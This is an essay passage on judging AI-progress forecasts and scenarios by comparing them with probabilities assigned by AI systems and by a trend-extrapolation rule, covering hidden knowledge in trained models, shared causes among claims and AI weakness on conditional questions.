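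The method would be particularly useful for scenarios, which seldom include probabilities. If an AI assigned probabilities to 35 claims in a scenario and they added up to 12, a scenario that got 19 right would have seven more hits than expected. A scenario full of safe claims might also get 19 right, but its probabilities might add up to 20, leaving it with one fewer than expected. Misses count automatically because every claim is in the total. But the claims would share causes, so seven extra hits might reflect only one or two good judgments.

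Old predictions are hard to judge by comparing them with an AI's forecasts. A model trained in 2026 has seen data showing that ChatGPT succeeded, and it can't reliably forecast without using that information. Language models from 2021 lack the information, but they were poor forecasters. The comparison therefore can't settle how impressive *What 2026 Looks Like* was. It can only be fair to predictions made from now on, and ideally the AI should make its forecast before it is given the prediction.

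AI progress is also the subject where the standard is least reliable. According to Alexander, AI superforecasters underestimate it just as human ones do. If 20% was a better estimate than their 5% for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, someone who confidently predicted this would get up to 4.3 bits of credit when they deserved at most 2.3. The error would favour everyone who expects fast progress over everyone who expects slow progress, and the dispute between these two groups is the one people want to settle. It would matter less when comparing two people who both expect fast progress.

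Scenarios raise a further difficulty because they consist largely of conditional claims, such as that research will speed up if companies automate coding. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in November 2026.

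When a prominent person publishes a forecast, it seems worth archiving the probabilities that several AI systems and a simple rule that extends current trends give each claim. The trend rule is a useful comparison because it has often beaten human forecasters, who tend to doubt that AI progress will continue. A correct forecast would deserve some attention if both the AI systems and the trend rule had given it a low probability. If the trend already pointed to it, the forecaster may only have taken the trend more seriously than others did.
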